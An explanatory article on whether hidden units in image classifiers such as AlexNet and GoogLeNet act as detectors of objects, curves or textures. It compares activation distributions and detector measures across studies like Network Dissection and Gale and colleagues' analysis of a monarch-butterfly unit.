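# Neurons as pattern detectors in image classifiers: what bimodal activation distributions do and do not show

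## Units, activations and the question of what they respond to

A convolutional neural network is a program that passes an image, represented as a grid of numbers, through a series of layers. In an image classifier, the last layer gives a score for each class on a fixed list (goldfish, school bus, teapot and so on), and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. The layers in between contain hidden units, each of which computes numbers from the layer before. GoogLeNet, a much-studied network from 2014, has roughly seven thousand hidden units. Nobody chose what each unit should compute, so researchers ask whether a given unit responds to a pattern that a person could name, such as an object, a shape or a texture, and whether that pattern helps to tell the classes apart.

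If individual units often respond to meaningful patterns, people can study a network piece by piece. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argue for this approach in *Zoom In*. They traced how units for wheels and windows feed a unit for cars, and interpreted the weights on those connections as a small algorithm. They also acknowledged that researchers disagree about whether meaningful units exist, and that some units are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several unrelated patterns. One unit in GoogLeNet, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

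Checking units by hand is slow. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) asked people to work out which of two images would activate a given unit more strongly. They estimated that doing this for every unit in GoogLeNet would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. Plotting a unit's activations over many images needs no human judges and costs very little, so it would be useful to know whether the shape of that plot, especially two separate peaks, can show that the unit responds to a pattern that matters for the task.

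### From pixels to class scores

The basic operation in a convolutional network is sliding a filter across an image. The Stanford lecture slides *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) start from a colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the image is a block of 32 × 32 × 3 numbers. A filter is a smaller block of weights, say 5 × 5 × 3. The network places the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each of the 75 weights by the number underneath it, sums the products and adds one further number, the bias. The result is a single value that is high when the patch of image resembles the pattern of weights. The network then shifts the filter by one pixel and repeats the calculation. A 5 × 5 filter fits into the image at 28 places across and 28 down, so the output is a 28 × 28 grid, called an activation map or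 feature map.

A layer has many filters, and each produces its own map, called a channel. Six filters that each produce a 28 × 28 map give a block of 28 × 28 × 6 numbers, which is the input to the next layer. Each filter in that layer spans all six channels, so it can respond to combinations of what the earlier filters detected.

A nonlinearity sits between one layer and the next. In most of the classifiers relevant here, it is ReLU, the function max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The pre-activation is the number that goes into ReLU, and the post-activation is the number that comes out. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give an example with inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A unit with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 computes 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, which ReLU leaves unchanged. A unit with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 computes −3.018,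 which ReLU replaces with 0, so the next layer receives the same value as it would if the sum were −300.

Many networks also shrink their maps by pooling. Max pooling divides a map into small windows, often 2 × 2, and keeps only the highest number in each, so a window with the values 1, 1, 5 and 6 becomes a single 6. Small shifts of the image then make little difference to the output. Depth and pooling both widen the receptive field, the patch of the original image that can affect a given value. Without pooling, if filters are K pixels wide and move one pixel at a time, the receptive field after L layers is 1 + L(K − 1) pixels wide, so three layers of 5 × 5 filters cover 13 pixels. Li and colleagues note that filters in the first layer often come to match edges and contrasts of colour, while deeper ones tend to respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters.

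The older networks end in a few fully connected layers. Each unit in these layers takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the previous layer, so it gives one value per image rather than a map. The last layer has one unit per class, and a function called softmax converts those units' scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

All the weights come from training, which runs labelled images through the network, computes a loss (a number that is large when the scores favour the wrong class) and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The only guidance is the label, which gives "school bus" for the whole picture and nothing about wheels, windows or the colour yellow. Any unit that responds to wheels does so because this happened to lower the loss, or as a by-product of something else that did. *Curve Detectors*, a long study of a few units in GoogLeNet, discusses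 this point at length, because units that respond to curves appeared even though curves are many steps removed from the classes in the labels.

### The networks and the image collections

Most of the evidence comes from a few networks and two collections of photographs. ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, mostly objects and animals. Places is a collection of scenes such as kitchens, living rooms and coasts. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used two versions of it, Places205, with 2.4 million images in 205 categories, and Places365, with 1.6 million in 365. Whether a network is trained on objects or scenes affects what counts as task-relevant. For example, a lamp is a class of its own in object classification but only a clue when the task is to distinguish bedrooms from kitchens.

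AlexNet's results on ImageNet in 2012 began the modern period of the field. The network has five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. Its conv5 layer has 256 channels, and the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7 have 4,096 units each. Researchers refer to its units by layer and number, so "fc6.1199" is unit 1,199 of fc6. VGG-16 is a deeper network with a similar design and has thirteen convolutional layers before the fully connected ones. GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, won the ImageNet classification contest in 2014. Its layers have names like "mixed3b", or just "3b". ResNet is a family of much deeper networks with shortcut connections that carry a layer's input past it. The number in a name such as ResNet-50 or ResNet-152 is the number of layers.

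Li and colleagues date the dominance of convolutional networks in computer vision to roughly 2012 to 2020, after which transformers took over. Researchers still study single channels of ImageNet classifiers. For example, *What is Missing?* (2026) examines channels whose activation falls when a particular pattern appears in the image.

### Recording what a unit does

Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a whole map of values, and Feucht and Bau point out that researchers disagree about what to call a neuron. Some mean the filter with its entire map, while others call that a channel and use "neuron" for one position in the map. From here on, "unit" means the whole feature map, as it does in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018). This is the natural choice for asking about patterns, because the filter applies the same weights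 at every position and a wheel on the left of the picture should count as much as a wheel on the right.

One unit produces many activations for a single image. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) reports hundreds of evaluations per image in GoogLeNet. An activation distribution records how a unit's activations spread over a set of images, so anyone who wants one has to decide what to do with the many values from each image.

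The procedure itself is simple. One takes a trained network, leaves its weights as they are, picks a unit and a set of images, runs the images through and writes down the unit's output. The decisions are whether to read the output before or after ReLU, and whether to write down every position, the highest value in the map or the average. An invented unit with a 3 × 3 map shows how much hangs on them. Suppose that its pre-activations for image A are

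| | | |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | −3 | −5 |
| −2 | 9 | −1 |
| −6 | −3 | −3 |

and for image B

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| −2 | 2 | −3 |
| 1 | 1 | −4 |

Image A has one spot to which the unit responds strongly. Image B has nothing of the kind, only a faint response over much of the picture. The possible records are these:

| What one writes down | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Every position, before ReLU | nine values from −6 to 9 | nine values from −4 to 2 |
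| Every position, after ReLU | eight zeros and a 9 | three zeros, three 1s, three 2s |
| Maximum, before or after ReLU | 9 | 2 |
| Mean, before ReLU | −2 | 0 |
| Mean, after ReLU | 1 | 1 |

Every row compares the same unit's activations on the same two images. Image A has a much higher maximum activation than image B. Their means after ReLU are identical, and image B has the higher mean before ReLU.

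The effect is stronger on maps of realistic size. A 14 × 14 map has 196 positions, so a single 9 among 195 zeros gives a mean below 0.05. Suppose a pattern occurs in one image out of ten and excites the unit at one position each time. A tenth of the values in a plot of maxima are then high, but in a plot of all positions only one value in 1,960 is, which is too few to see on an ordinary scale.

Published work uses all of these conventions, usually for good reasons. Bau and colleagues take the distribution over every position because they want to know where in the picture a unit responds. Ramtoula, Gadd and colleagues (2023), in *Visual DNA*, also use every position. For each unit, they divide the range of activations into 1,000 bins and count the values in each bin over all images and positions. Zimmermann and colleagues average over the map, as do Morcos and colleagues. *Activation Atlases*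 draws one random position from each of a million images, which for image A above would pick the 9 only one time in nine. *Curve Detectors* offers an argument for using the maximum, which is that when a max-pooling layer follows, only the highest value in each window is passed on.

Recording activations before or after ReLU changes the plot just as much. Unit 3b:379 in GoogLeNet, the main subject of *Curve Detectors*, has a mean pre-activation of about −200 and is positive in only 11% of cases. The distribution before ReLU shows how far below zero the other 89% lie, but ReLU sets them all to exactly zero, which produces a tall spike there however they were distributed. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, recorded AlexNet's unit fc6.1199 after ReLU and found an activation of exactly 0 for 596,734 images, about 83% of the total.

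A unit's activation distribution also depends on which images are used. A unit that responds to snow will seem inactive on a collection of kitchen images. Gale and colleagues kept only the images that AlexNet classified correctly, 721,536 out of about 1.3 million. This makes sense for studying how the network classifies images correctly, but it excludes all the cases where a unit may have contributed to an error. Ramtoula and colleagues found that activation ranges differed so much between units that they rescaled each unit's activations before comparing them. An activation of 40 therefore means little without knowing the unit's other activations.

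### The picture with two peaks

Activations are usually shown in a density plot, a smooth curve with activation on the horizontal axis and a height that shows how common each activation is. Imagine a classifier that separates cars from boats and has a unit that responds to wheels. Most images have no wheel, and their activations stay near zero, with some scatter, forming a tall peak on the left. Images with wheels produce much higher activations, also with some scatter, which form a second and probably smaller peak on the right. Few images fall in the valley between. Someone who saw only the curve might well conclude that the unit sorts images into two kinds, "pattern absent" and "pattern present". If that is right, the unit is a detector for the pattern, at least to some standard of hits and false alarms, and the valley is the obvious place to set the threshold.

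Dawson and Medler (1996), in *Of Mushrooms and Machine Learning*, trained a network with four hidden units to sort 8,124 descriptions of mushrooms into edible and inedible. They then recorded each unit's activation for every description, which they called wiretapping, and plotted the results as dots along a line. The dots fell into distinct bands, and the mushrooms within a band shared definite features. In two of one unit's bands, for example, every mushroom had a foul odour. However, their units used an unusual, bell-shaped activation function, and earlier work by the same group had not found such bands to be typical of networks with the then-standard logistic function.

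Zimmermann and colleagues describe a widespread hypothesis about image classifiers, that a channel's activation corresponds to the presence of some feature in the input. *Filtered Batch Normalization* (2020) argues that a unit that gives high activations only to certain features should behave roughly like a switch, with an "off" group and an "on" group of activations. This is hard to reconcile with another common assumption, that pre-activations follow a Gaussian, the single-peaked bell curve. To test this, the paper takes one randomly chosen channel in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network and plots its activations before ReLU over the whole validation set. They look Gaussian, apart from some unusually large values. Zimmermann and colleagues also report a single peak that tapers off smoothly for the units they plotted. However, the large values in the VGG-16 network could come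 from a pattern that occurs in very few images, since its high activations would be too sparse to form a second peak.

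## When a unit counts as a detector: the case of object classes

Whether the imaginary wheel unit would count as a detector depends on the rates of hits and false alarms required, and researchers disagree about what those should be. Object classes are useful for comparing standards because ImageNet labels every photograph, so anyone can count how many photographs of goldfish or school buses produce an activation above a given level. Working with similar networks, some researchers have reported more than a hundred object detectors in a single layer, while others have reported none.

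### Standards for a detector

In 1972 the physiologist Horace Barlow used the term "trigger feature" for the particular pattern of stimulation that makes a sensory neuron fire. He also proposed that faster firing means greater certainty that the feature is present. The term does not specify how often the neuron may fire without the pattern or stay silent in its presence, which later measures quantified.

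Suppose someone runs ten photographs through a network, four of monarch butterflies and six of other things. One unit's activations are 9, 8, 3 and 0 for the monarchs and 7, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0 for the rest. The main measures then come out as follows:

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Localist unit | every activation for the class is higher than every other activation | no, because 3 and 0 are below 7 |
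| Precision among the top images | images of the class among the n most activating ones, divided by n | 2/3 = 0.67 for n = 3 |
| Class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS) | (a − b) / (a + b), where a is the mean activation for the class and b the mean for everything else | (5 − 1.67) / (5 + 1.67) = 0.50 |
| Recall at perfect precision | images of the class above the highest activation from any other class, divided by all images of the class | 2/4 = 0.50 |
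| Maximum informedness | recall + specificity − 1, at the threshold where this is highest | 0.75 + 0.83 − 1 = 0.58 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | cases where the unit is active and the pattern is present, divided by cases where at least one of these holds | 3/5 = 0.60 with the threshold at 3 |

Recall, or the hit rate, is the share of the class's images with activations above a threshold. Specificity is the share of all other images with activations below it. One minus specificity is the false-positive rate, so informedness is recall minus the false-positive rate. A unit whose activations are unrelated to the class scores about 0, and a perfect detector scores 1.

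Some researchers call a localist unit a "grandmother cell", after the idea of a neuron that responds only to one's own grandmother. This standard is very demanding, but Gale and colleagues point to small recurrent networks, trained to recall series of words, in which some units met it for single letters or words.

Precision among the top images is much easier to satisfy because it ignores all the others. CCMAS uses all the images but reduces their activations to two averages. Morcos and colleagues introduced this index and found that it poorly predicts how much a network depends on a unit. For convolutional units, *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020) averages the activation over the feature map before computing the index. The index is 0 for a unit with the same mean activation for every class and 1 for a unit that only one class activates.

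### Object detectors in scene classifiers

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) compared two AlexNet networks, one trained on the objects in ImageNet and the other on the scenes in Places205. They ran about 200,000 images through both and selected those that activated each unit most. To find which part of an image activated the unit, they made about 5,000 copies of each selected image, covered a different small patch in each copy and recorded how the activation changed. In pool5, the pooled output of the last convolutional layer, the regions that affected a unit's activation were about 72 pixels wide in the scene network, although the architecture would allow 195.

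Paid workers then looked at the top 60 images for each unit, cut down to those regions. They wrote a word or phrase for the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and classified the theme as a simple element or colour, a material or texture, a surface, an object part, an object or a scene. If 50 of the 60 images fitted "lamp", the unit had a precision of 0.83. Around 60% of the units in each layer passed the cut-off of 0.75.

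By this standard, 141 of the 256 pool5 units in the scene network detected objects and 115 did not. Fifteen units detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps. Each lamp unit responded to a particular type of lamp. Nobody had given this network labels for any of these objects. The ImageNet network had fifteen units that detected dogs.

Zhou and colleagues also asked why the units responded to these objects and not others. For each kind of object, they counted the scene categories for which it was the most useful object for recognition. The number of units per object correlated at 0.84 with this count, but only at 0.54 with how common the object was in the pictures. This is good evidence that the network's units favour objects that are relevant to the task. It doesn't show that any single unit is a good detector. Precision among the top 60 images doesn't show this either,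 because it leaves out all the lamps to which a lamp unit fails to respond. A test on pictures with every object labelled is therefore also needed. Zhou and colleagues ran one on SUN, a collection of scene photographs, measuring recall as well as precision, and report that many of the units located their objects very well.

*Network Dissection* replaced the workers with a collection of labelled images called Broden. Its labels cover 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, and most of them mark individual pixels. For each unit, Bau and colleagues set a threshold that only 0.5% of activations exceed across all positions in all images. They enlarged the unit's activation map to the size of the image, marked the area above the threshold and computed its IoU with each concept. A unit counted as a detector if its best IoU was above 0.04.

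An IoU cut-off of 0.04 is low in one sense. If a unit's active area and a concept cover equally many positions, only about 8% of the active area has to fall on the concept. But when both cover 0.5% of positions, chance alone would put 0.5% of the active area on the concept, so the required overlap is about fifteen times what chance would give. The cut-off is hard to reach for large concepts. A unit that is active at 0.5% of positions cannot score more than 0.05 for a concept that covers 10% of them, even if all of that activity falls on the concept. Bau and colleagues found that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors in every network, but not which networks have more.

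In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) report that human raters accepted a written description for 194 of the 256 conv5 units in AlexNet trained on Places205. Of these, 114 were for objects, 23 for textures, 21 for scenes, 16 for parts, 12 for colours and 8 for materials. In conv1, only 2 of the 57 units with an accepted description were for objects. The raters also judged automatically generated labels for these units, and accepted 71% of them in conv5 but only 37% in conv1. For descriptions written by people, the figures were 91% in conv5 and 82% in conv1.

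Bau and colleagues tested whether almost anything would match one of the 1,197 concepts at such a low cut-off. They replaced the 256 conv5 units of a scene-trained AlexNet with 256 random mixtures of them. The mixtures are a rotation of the original activations, so they contain exactly the same information, and a network with retrained upper layers classified scenes about equally well from either version (51.7% against 51.9%). But the mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. Individual units therefore match nameable concepts far more often than arbitrary combinations of units do, which would not happen if anything could meet the standard.

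The concepts that units match also depend on the training task. Zhou and colleagues found almost no colour units in a network that had learned to colour grey photographs. When they continued training an ImageNet-trained network on Places, a unit for white dogs became a unit for waterfalls. About 54% of the conv5 units kept the same concept.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues applied the method to a VGG-16 trained on Places365. They raised the active share to 1% of positions and used a segmentation model, which labels every pixel, to mark 1,825 concepts. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. These are counts of distinct concepts, and several units can match the same one.

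Their main example is unit 150, which responds to airplanes, with an IoU of 0.09. "Airplane" is not one of the network's classes, though "airfield", "hangar" and "runway" are. They also tested the unit on ImageNet, which the network had not been trained to classify. A threshold of 23.4 on the unit's highest activation in an image separated airliners and warplanes from everything else with a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity) of 85.6%. They show this with two density curves, one for 1,000 airplane images and one for 1,000 others. Drawing separate curves requires labels. A plot of unlabelled images would combine both groups into one curve, and in ImageNet only about 1 image in 500 would show an airplane.

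### The search for class detectors in AlexNet

Gale and colleagues compared the measures on the same units. They recorded the activations of 233 units in conv5, 2,738 in fc6 and 2,239 in fc7 on the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that AlexNet classified correctly. None of the 5,210 units was localist.

By other measures, many of the units looked highly selective. In fc7, 14 units had a precision above 0.9, and 1,487, about two thirds of the sample, had a CCMAS above 0.9. But the highest recall at perfect precision for any unit was 0.08. That unit, fc7.255, had a precision of 0.97 and a CCMAS of 0.90, yet at least one image of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the monarch butterfly images did.

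Gale and colleagues are especially critical of CCMAS. The hidden unit with the highest score, fc7.31 at 0.94, had only 11 images of the relevant class among its top 100, and fc6.582, which scored 0.93, had only one. Scores can be this high because many units output zero for most images, which makes b, the mean activation for all other images, very small. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 for one image out of a hundred in a class and 0 for everything else. Then a, the mean for the class, is 0.01 and b is 0, so the unit gets a perfect score of 1. A unit that gives 0.9 for every image of one class and 0.8 for every other image scores only 0.06, although it separates the class perfectly.

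The index also does not single out one class. Unit fc7.0 scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among its top images was orangutans. Across units in fc7, the best class scored 0.848 on average and the second-best 0.831.

Gale and colleagues tested all 49 units that Network Dissection had labelled as "bus" detectors across three networks, using one layer from each. They used 100 images from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, including 300 images of school buses, trolleybuses or minibuses. All 49 units had a higher mean activation for buses than for other images. The best unit had 58 buses among the 100 images that activated it most, and nine units had none.

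A random hundred images would have only about a one in four chance of including a bus, so 58 is far from a poor result. ImageNet also gives each photograph a single label, so a bus in the background of a photograph labelled "parking meter" counts against the unit. But these points do little to explain the results for the nine units with no buses at all. Something other than buses activates those units most strongly in ImageNet, so the label was misleading outside the image collection that produced it.

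Gale and colleagues also ran a study with human participants. They used activation maximisation, in which a second network generates fairly realistic images that strongly activate a given unit. They made a grid of 100 such images for each unit. Five or six people looked at each grid, said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common, and named it if so. The researchers told them to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture.

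| Layer | Units where at least 80% answered yes | Of these, how often the name matched the class of the most activating photograph |
|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 4.3% | 34.1% |
| fc6 | 3.1% | 23.3% |
| Output layer | 59.3% | 95.4% |

Each unit in the output layer is meant to respond to one class, yet about 40% of them failed the test, so the test misses many units that do respond to objects. These misses are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 59% and 4%. Some of the rest arises because the question was about objects, so "no" was the correct answer for units that detect curves or fur. Zhou and colleagues had reported far more object units in 2014, but their workers looked at pieces of real photographs, and their highest figures came from a network trained on scenes.

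A unit may also detect a kind of object that is not an ImageNet class. Every participant saw an object in the images generated for unit conv5.183, and they named it "dogs". ImageNet has no class for dogs in general but divides them into more than a hundred breeds, so a unit that responded perfectly to dogs would have low precision and low recall at perfect precision for each breed. The finding that AlexNet has no units for single ImageNet classes therefore leaves open whether it has good detectors for broader kinds of object, or for parts that many classes share.

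### One unit and 1,241 butterflies

Unit fc6.1199 shows how much the measures can differ. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 show monarch butterflies, a precision of 0.98. Its CCMAS is about 0.92 and its maximum informedness is 0.82. It is clearly a monarch detector by the standard Zhou and colleagues used in 2014.

There are 1,241 monarchs among the correctly classified images, however, and the top 60 contain fewer than 5% of them. The others spread over the whole range of activations. Their mean is about 39, the maximum is 95, and 72 monarchs have an activation of exactly zero. Since the unit outputs zero for 596,734 images altogether, one can also work out what happens if any activation above zero counts as a detection:

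| Threshold | Monarchs above it | Other images above it | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the top 60 images | 59 | 1 | 4.8% | 98% |
| Anything above zero | 1,169 | about 123,600 | 94% | 0.9% |

Almost every image above the high threshold is a monarch, but nearly all monarchs fall below it. Lowering the threshold to the second value includes nearly every monarch, along with more than a hundred times as many other images. Gale and colleagues suggest that a reasonable detector might need some threshold at which hits outnumber both misses and false alarms. The unit doesn't meet this standard at either threshold in the table. It could still meet it at a threshold in between, if at least 621 monarchs and a smaller number of other images were above that threshold. Gale and colleagues computed recall at 100% and 95% precision, but checking this standard requires recall at 50% precision.

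### False alarms when the pattern is rare

In *Are there any 'object detectors'*, Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images that activate fc6.1199 at the threshold with the highest informedness are false alarms. The figure is the same for another monarch unit, number 3290, which had the highest informedness of any unit (0.91). The lowest false-alarm rate across all units was 96%.

But "false-alarm rate" can refer to two things. The methods section defines it as the share of non-butterfly images that are above the threshold, which is the false-positive rate. The 99% is the share of images above the threshold that are not butterflies, which statisticians call the false discovery rate. It cannot be the false-positive rate, because informedness is recall minus the false-positive rate. Recall cannot exceed 1, so a unit with an informedness of 0.82 has a false-positive rate of at most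 0.18. For fc6.1199, the 72 monarchs at zero mean that recall is at most 0.94 and the false-positive rate is at most about 0.12.

The two rates differ so much because only about 1 image in 580 shows a monarch. Suppose that at the best threshold the unit has a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.08, which would give the reported informedness of 0.82. The unit would then detect 0.9 × 1,241, or about 1,117, monarchs, but it would also be active for 0.08 × 720,295, or about 57,600, other images. Around 98% of the images that activate the unit above the threshold would not be monarchs, even though the unit would stay below the threshold for 92% of non-monarch images.

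If the same unit were tested on 1,241 monarchs and only 1,241 other images, there would be about 99 false alarms, and 92% of the images above the threshold would be monarchs. In general, with recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate p, precision is rp / (rp + f(1 − p)). When p is 1 in 580 and r is 0.9, hits outnumber false alarms only if f is below about 0.16%.

The published figure is also slightly too high, even as a false discovery rate. Since 72 monarch images have zero activation and informedness is 0.82, at most about 98.7% of the images above the threshold can show something other than a monarch. For unit 3290 the limit is about 98.1%. Counting every activation above zero gives 99.1% for fc6.1199, but informedness at that threshold is only 0.77. These discrepancies are small and don't change the conclusion that nearly all of the unit's activations come from other images.

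So the objection to the 99% figure is only partly successful. It shows that the unit separates monarchs from other images quite well, which the figure alone would not suggest. It does not show that an active unit means a monarch is present. For someone who wants to read the unit's output that way, the false discovery rate is the right measure, and at over 99% it is far too high.

A unit that is a poor detector of a class on its own can still help the network recognise that class, because the next layer receives input from thousands of units at once. In the illustration, an active unit multiplies the odds of a monarch by 0.9/0.08, or about 11, which raises them from 1 in 580 to roughly 1 in 52. If three units had these rates and made their errors independently, finding all three active would raise the odds to about 2.5 to 1 in favour of a monarch. Real units share many of their errors, so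 the gain would be smaller.

### Disagreements about words and about facts

The monarch unit scores better than the airplane unit. Informedness is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so the monarch unit's informedness of 0.82 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 91%, compared with 85.6% for the airplane unit. Yet Bau and colleagues presented the airplane unit in 2020 as an object detector, while Gale and colleagues presented the monarch unit as an example of something that people wrongly call a detector.

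The comparison slightly disadvantages the airplane unit, which was tested on photographs from a collection its network had never trained on, while fc6.1199 was tested on training images that AlexNet classified correctly. But it suggests that much of the dispute is about the meaning of "detector". Airplanes are rare in ImageNet too, so if the airplane unit's false-positive and false-negative rates are equal, nearly 99% of the ImageNet images above its threshold show something else. Gale and colleagues themselves say that how selective a detector must be is a terminological point.

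Other disagreements are factual. One is whether a label that fits a unit's top images also fits the rest of its activations, and for fc6.1199 it plainly does not. Another is which label is correct. Monarchs may just be the best examples of something broader that the unit responds to, such as butterflies in general or orange and black patterns. Other butterflies could account for at most 6,500 of the tens of thousands of false alarms, because ImageNet has five other butterfly classes with at most 1,300 training images each. Gale and colleagues think the unit responds to unknown features that are more frequent in monarchs than in other classes.

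Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether the usual measures can distinguish a right label from a wrong one. For units with a known concept, they made the label too narrow by deleting half the positive labels at random, or too broad by adding as many false ones. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five of the 18 measures they tested did so: IoU, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve.

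Precision among the top images, which Oikarinen and colleagues call "recall" because they treat the unit's activity as the thing to predict, never fell when the label became too broad. A unit whose top images are all monarchs also has a perfect score for "butterfly", "insect" and "animal". Informedness, which is equivalent to what they call inverse balanced accuracy, often failed to fall when the label became too narrow. If we delete the labels of 620 of the 1,241 monarchs, a perfect monarch unit's responses to those 620 images count as false alarms, but among more than 720,000 other images they lower informedness only from 1 to 0.999.

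Informedness fails here because monarchs are rare, and Oikarinen and colleagues trace most of the failures in their tests to rare concepts. Precision among the top images fails for a different reason, which is that it doesn't detect when a label is too broad, no matter how common the concept is. IoU passes the tests, so Network Dissection uses a sound measure, but this does not justify a cut-off as low as 0.04.

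Whether networks newer than AlexNet have more selective units is also an empirical question. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) compared labelled units in a ResNet-50 and several vision transformers, and found the same general order in both, with colours in the early layers, textures and materials in the middle and objects towards the end. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) searched vision transformers with up to 5 billion parameters for units whose activations closely match those of a unit in an independently trained network. A network with ten times as many units has only about three to five times as many of these shared units.

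Dravid and colleagues then showed the language model GPT-5.4 the 20 most activating images for samples of units and asked whether the images had a single visual feature in common. In larger networks, the answer was yes more often for shared units and less often for the others. This suggests that as networks get larger, the number of clean units grows, but the number of mixed units grows faster. But looking at the top 20 images has the same limitation as looking at the top 60. A unit like fc6.1199 would probably pass, and the test doesn't show how many images with the feature rank lower.

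The strongest single unit that Dravid and colleagues report is in a language model and has counterparts in other models. They ranked functions from a large collection of computer code by the unit's activation and kept the highest-ranking ones, up to the total size of the collection's JavaScript portion. This selection matched the JavaScript functions with an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0.06 for a random selection. Another unit in the same model, which also activates on JavaScript but has no counterpart in other models, scored 0.09. The first unit's score shows that a hidden unit can come close to the localist standard for a fairly rare category, at least in text.

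## Units that respond to shapes, textures and other visual patterns

A unit that fails as an object detector might still detect something simpler well, such as a curve or a texture. Curves appear in photographs of clocks, cups and snakes, so a unit that responded perfectly to curves would score badly as a detector of any of those classes. ImageNet has no labels for curves, so researchers need some other way to count hits and false alarms.

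### Curve detectors in GoogLeNet

Few units in any image classifier have had as much attention as 3b:379. It is one of ten units in GoogLeNet's layer 3b that respond to curves, each at a different orientation. The researchers who studied them expected the work to take a week and spent months on it. They split the statement that these units detect curves into four claims, which need different evidence:

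| Claim | Meaning | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | Curves themselves activate the unit, not something that tends to accompany them | Feature visualisation, attribution |
| Generality | The unit responds to many kinds of curve, whatever their size, colour or brightness | Synthetic curves |
| Purity | The unit has no second, unrelated pattern to which it responds | Photographs labelled by hand, attribution |
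| Family | The ten units together cover all orientations | Tuning curves |

Feature visualisation starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly changes its pixels to raise a unit's activation. For the curve units, this always produced curves, even when the researchers added a term that rewards images for differing from one another. Clocks appear in many of the photographs that activate 3b:379 most strongly, so the photographs alone could suggest that the unit detects clocks. The generated images contain the curve without the clock. But they only show what activates the unit most strongly, and it could still respond weakly to something other than curves.

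To check the rest of the range, one of the researchers sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing their activations, into four groups: curves close to the unit's preferred orientation, imperfect curves (such as those too flat or slightly rotated), images without a curve, and curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. The sample had a fixed number of images from each band of 100 activation units, so that strong activations were adequately represented. The groups separated cleanly by activation. Strong activations came from good curves and weak ones from imperfect curves. Pre-activations near zero mostly came from straight lines and images without arcs, and the most negative ones from curves facing the wrong way.

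Some images activated the unit even though the labeller had seen no curve in them. The researchers examined these with attribution, multiplying each output of the previous layer by its weight to get its exact contribution to the pre-activation. They then drew the patterns to which the contributing units respond. Many of the drawings showed faint curves that the labeller had missed, and the researchers suggest that in these cases the unit detects curves better than a person does. They may be right, but the argument is partly circular. The previous layer also has curve detectors, so the drawing will contain curves whenever those detectors are active, even by mistake.

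To test the claim that the units form a family, the researchers measured how each unit's activation changes with the orientation of a curve. Each unit's activation has a bell-shaped peak around one orientation, and as it falls, the next unit's rises. Other units, which respond to curves at two orientations, help fill the few remaining gaps.

The synthetic curves were simple drawings that varied in orientation and radius. Some of them raised the unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average over photographs. The unit responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and adding colour or filling in the shapes made little difference. Sharp corners activated it less than curves did, and the activation rose as the researchers rounded the corners into arcs. These results support the view that the unit detects curves in general. However, barely visible changes in orientation or curvature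 sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations, so the unit does not respond reliably to every individual curve.

The curve detectors also respond to small lines perpendicular to the curve, like the marks around a clock face, so "curve" is an incomplete description of them. The researchers have several possible explanations but no clear favourite. Units in the next layer are even harder to label. Photographs show that unit 4a:406 responds to the tops of cups and pans viewed from the side. A person who tested it only as a curve detector would find puzzling extra responses at two other angles and count many of its correct responses as errors.

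### How much of the unit's output comes from curves

Only 11% of 3b:379's pre-activations are above zero. In that range, the density decays exponentially, with no second peak. Strong activations, where the evidence for curves is best, are too rare to see on an ordinary density plot.

This makes the unit's recall hard to measure. When the researchers weighted their hand labels by how often each activation occurs, most of the images labelled as curves had weak activations or none. Labelling errors could produce this result even if the unit were perfect. Suppose a million image patches include 1,000 clear curves, all of which activate the unit strongly, and 890,000 patches that contain no curve and don't activate it at all. If the labeller wrongly sees a curve in 1% of the inactive patches, that adds 8,900 false curves, and the measured recall falls to about 10%. The researchers therefore did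 not publish a precision-recall curve.

They instead measured each activation level's contribution to the unit's expected value, which is its average output. This contribution is the activation's size multiplied by its frequency. Suppose that out of 1,000 activations, 890 are 0, 100 are 10 and 10 are 200. The total is 3,000, and the ten strongest activations contribute 2,000 of it, so 1% of the cases account for two thirds of the average output. If the positive activations follow an exponential distribution, the highest 19% of them contribute half of the total. For 3b:379, that would be only about 2% of all cases.

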